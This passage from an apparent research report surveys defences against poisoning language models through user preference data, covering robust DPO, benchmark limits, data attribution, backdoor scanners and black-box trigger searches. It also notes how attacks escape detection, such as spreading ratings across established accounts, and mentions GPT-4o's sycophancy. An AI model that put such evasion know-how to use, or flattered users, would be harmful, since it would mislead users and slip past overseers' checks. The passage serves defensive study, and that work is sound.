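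A limit on the average KL divergence can allow a large but narrow change. Suppose training raises the probability of a false answer about one subject from 1% to 90%. The KL divergence for questions on that subject is about 3.8. But if only one prompt in 10,000 concerns the subject and nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is about 0.0004. If every prompt instead had two equally likely responses and an update shifted their probabilities to 55% and 45%, the average would be about 0.005, or 13 times as much. A limit strict enough to block the false answer would therefore block most useful updates too.

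A developer can also limit the influence of individual ratings. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who reverses up to K of the N choices in a preference dataset. For each pair of responses, they calculate how much reversing the choice could change the training update. In their simplified model, this amount depends on how different the responses are but not on which one the rater preferred, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which choices were reversed.

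The method drops the K pairs with the greatest potential effect. If δ is the largest potential effect among the remaining pairs, the attacker can change the average update by at most Kδ/(N − K). With 10,000 pairs, K = 100 and δ = 0.5, that is about 0.005. Dropping pairs distorts training even when nobody is attacking, because some of the dropped pairs contain useful information. The guarantee covers simple models and reversed choices, but not new conversations written by an attacker.

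A developer can also give the new model and a trusted earlier version the same questions and compare their answers. This can reveal a narrow change that an average score would hide, but only if one of the questions concerns the affected subject. Ordinary updates change many answers, so reviewers may have thousands of harmless differences to check. If the earlier version was already poisoned, both versions may give the same false answer.

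### Tests before and during release

General benchmarks are poor at detecting narrow poisoning. When Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write the responses, the attack nearly always worked, but the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. When the attacker could only supply prompts and ratings, the score stayed at around 60%. According to Fendley and colleagues, unchanged performance on ordinary inputs is a standard measure of a successful poisoning attack, so attackers try to achieve it.

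Targeted tests can work better. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what their favourite things were, and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged 100% of tests of the poisoned models, but also 30% of tests of a clean one. If one model in 100 were poisoned, about 30 clean models would be flagged for each poisoned one. Direct questions did much worse when the attitude appeared only after a trigger, and Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

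Developers could choose better questions by looking at the training conversations. If an obscure product had received an unusual number of ratings, they could ask the old and new models about it.

Releasing a model to a few users first limits the damage from faults that many people notice, but it is much less useful for rare ones. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and one in a million concerns the poisoned subject. A trial with 1% of users would include such a conversation only once every ten days on average, and the user might not recognise the answer as false.

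If someone notices the fault, the company can go back to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but this also discards the update's improvements. The poisoned conversations remain in the company's data, so the next round of training could bring the fault back.

### Tracing a fault to its training examples

Developers can sometimes find the training examples that caused a fault. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, which had started to comply with some harmful requests after preference tuning, though no attacker was involved. They used the method described in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which ranks training examples with probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity). Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, and reversing the preferences in those examples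 reduced it by 78%. The method cost less than a tenth as much as two alternatives.

A model's general habits are harder to trace to particular training examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried several methods of finding the instruction-tuning examples behind such habits. Removing the examples these methods identified often worked worse than removing examples at random, except when the habit was refusing requests. A reader could not reproduce one of their initial measurements, so the result needs confirmation.

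Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty of tracing a behaviour to the training data that caused it. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small model by rewarding certain responses. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing those responses and retraining had made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. The rewarded responses were therefore a cause of the behaviour, but the tracing methods could not reliably identify them. In two of three runs, ranking training steps by the size of their updates worked as well as or better than the best tracing method. Results for individual responses also varied between runs.

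Nautiyal also cites research showing that the causes of sycophancy are spread so widely through preference data that filtering them out would remove much of the data. Tracing should therefore work better on a few hundred ratings that promote one claim than on the kind of feedback that probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

### Searching a model for backdoors

Other tools search the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. The scanner then looks for phrases that the model processes separately from the rest of the prompt and that make its output unusually predictable.

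The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026). Because only 13 clean models were tested, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence.

The scanner may also miss backdoors that the model doesn't readily reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor with a less specific trigger, and only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

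*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed the weights of small models. Its original test for backdoors wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. After correction for the size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all of the backdoored models in that run. A company that changes its training settings could therefore get false alarms from a detector that worked well before.

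A detector can also check individual responses while people use the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of 0.987–0.992 for a simple trigger in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a more complicated trigger in another model, the method remained nearly perfect, while two other detectors did little better than chance.

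All of these tools look for behaviour that a trigger switches on. They aren't designed to find a false claim that the model repeats to everyone.

### What developers and outsiders could notice

Developers would be much less likely to notice 200 similar ratings if they were spread over many established accounts, with varied wording and a plausible claim about an obscure subject. No published defence reliably catches that combination. But such an attack would take more work. In *LLM Hypnosis*, 200 ratings made the model write insecure code but did not make it volunteer invented facts. Developers who scan the code the model writes for common flaws would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

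Outsiders can run Microsoft's scanner on an open-weight model, but for most commercial models they can see only the outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a search that works with outputs alone, feeding each one back to the model as the next prompt. The search found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. It raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent, a search would need about 137 of them for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. However, in one of the six models tested, neither method found a trigger.

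Outsiders could look for false claims by asking a commercial model the same questions before and after each update, with web search and memory switched off. They would have to ask each question many times because answers vary. These tests could show that the model had changed, but not whether user conversations were responsible. To settle that, a company could let an independent auditor examine its training records without publishing its users' conversations.
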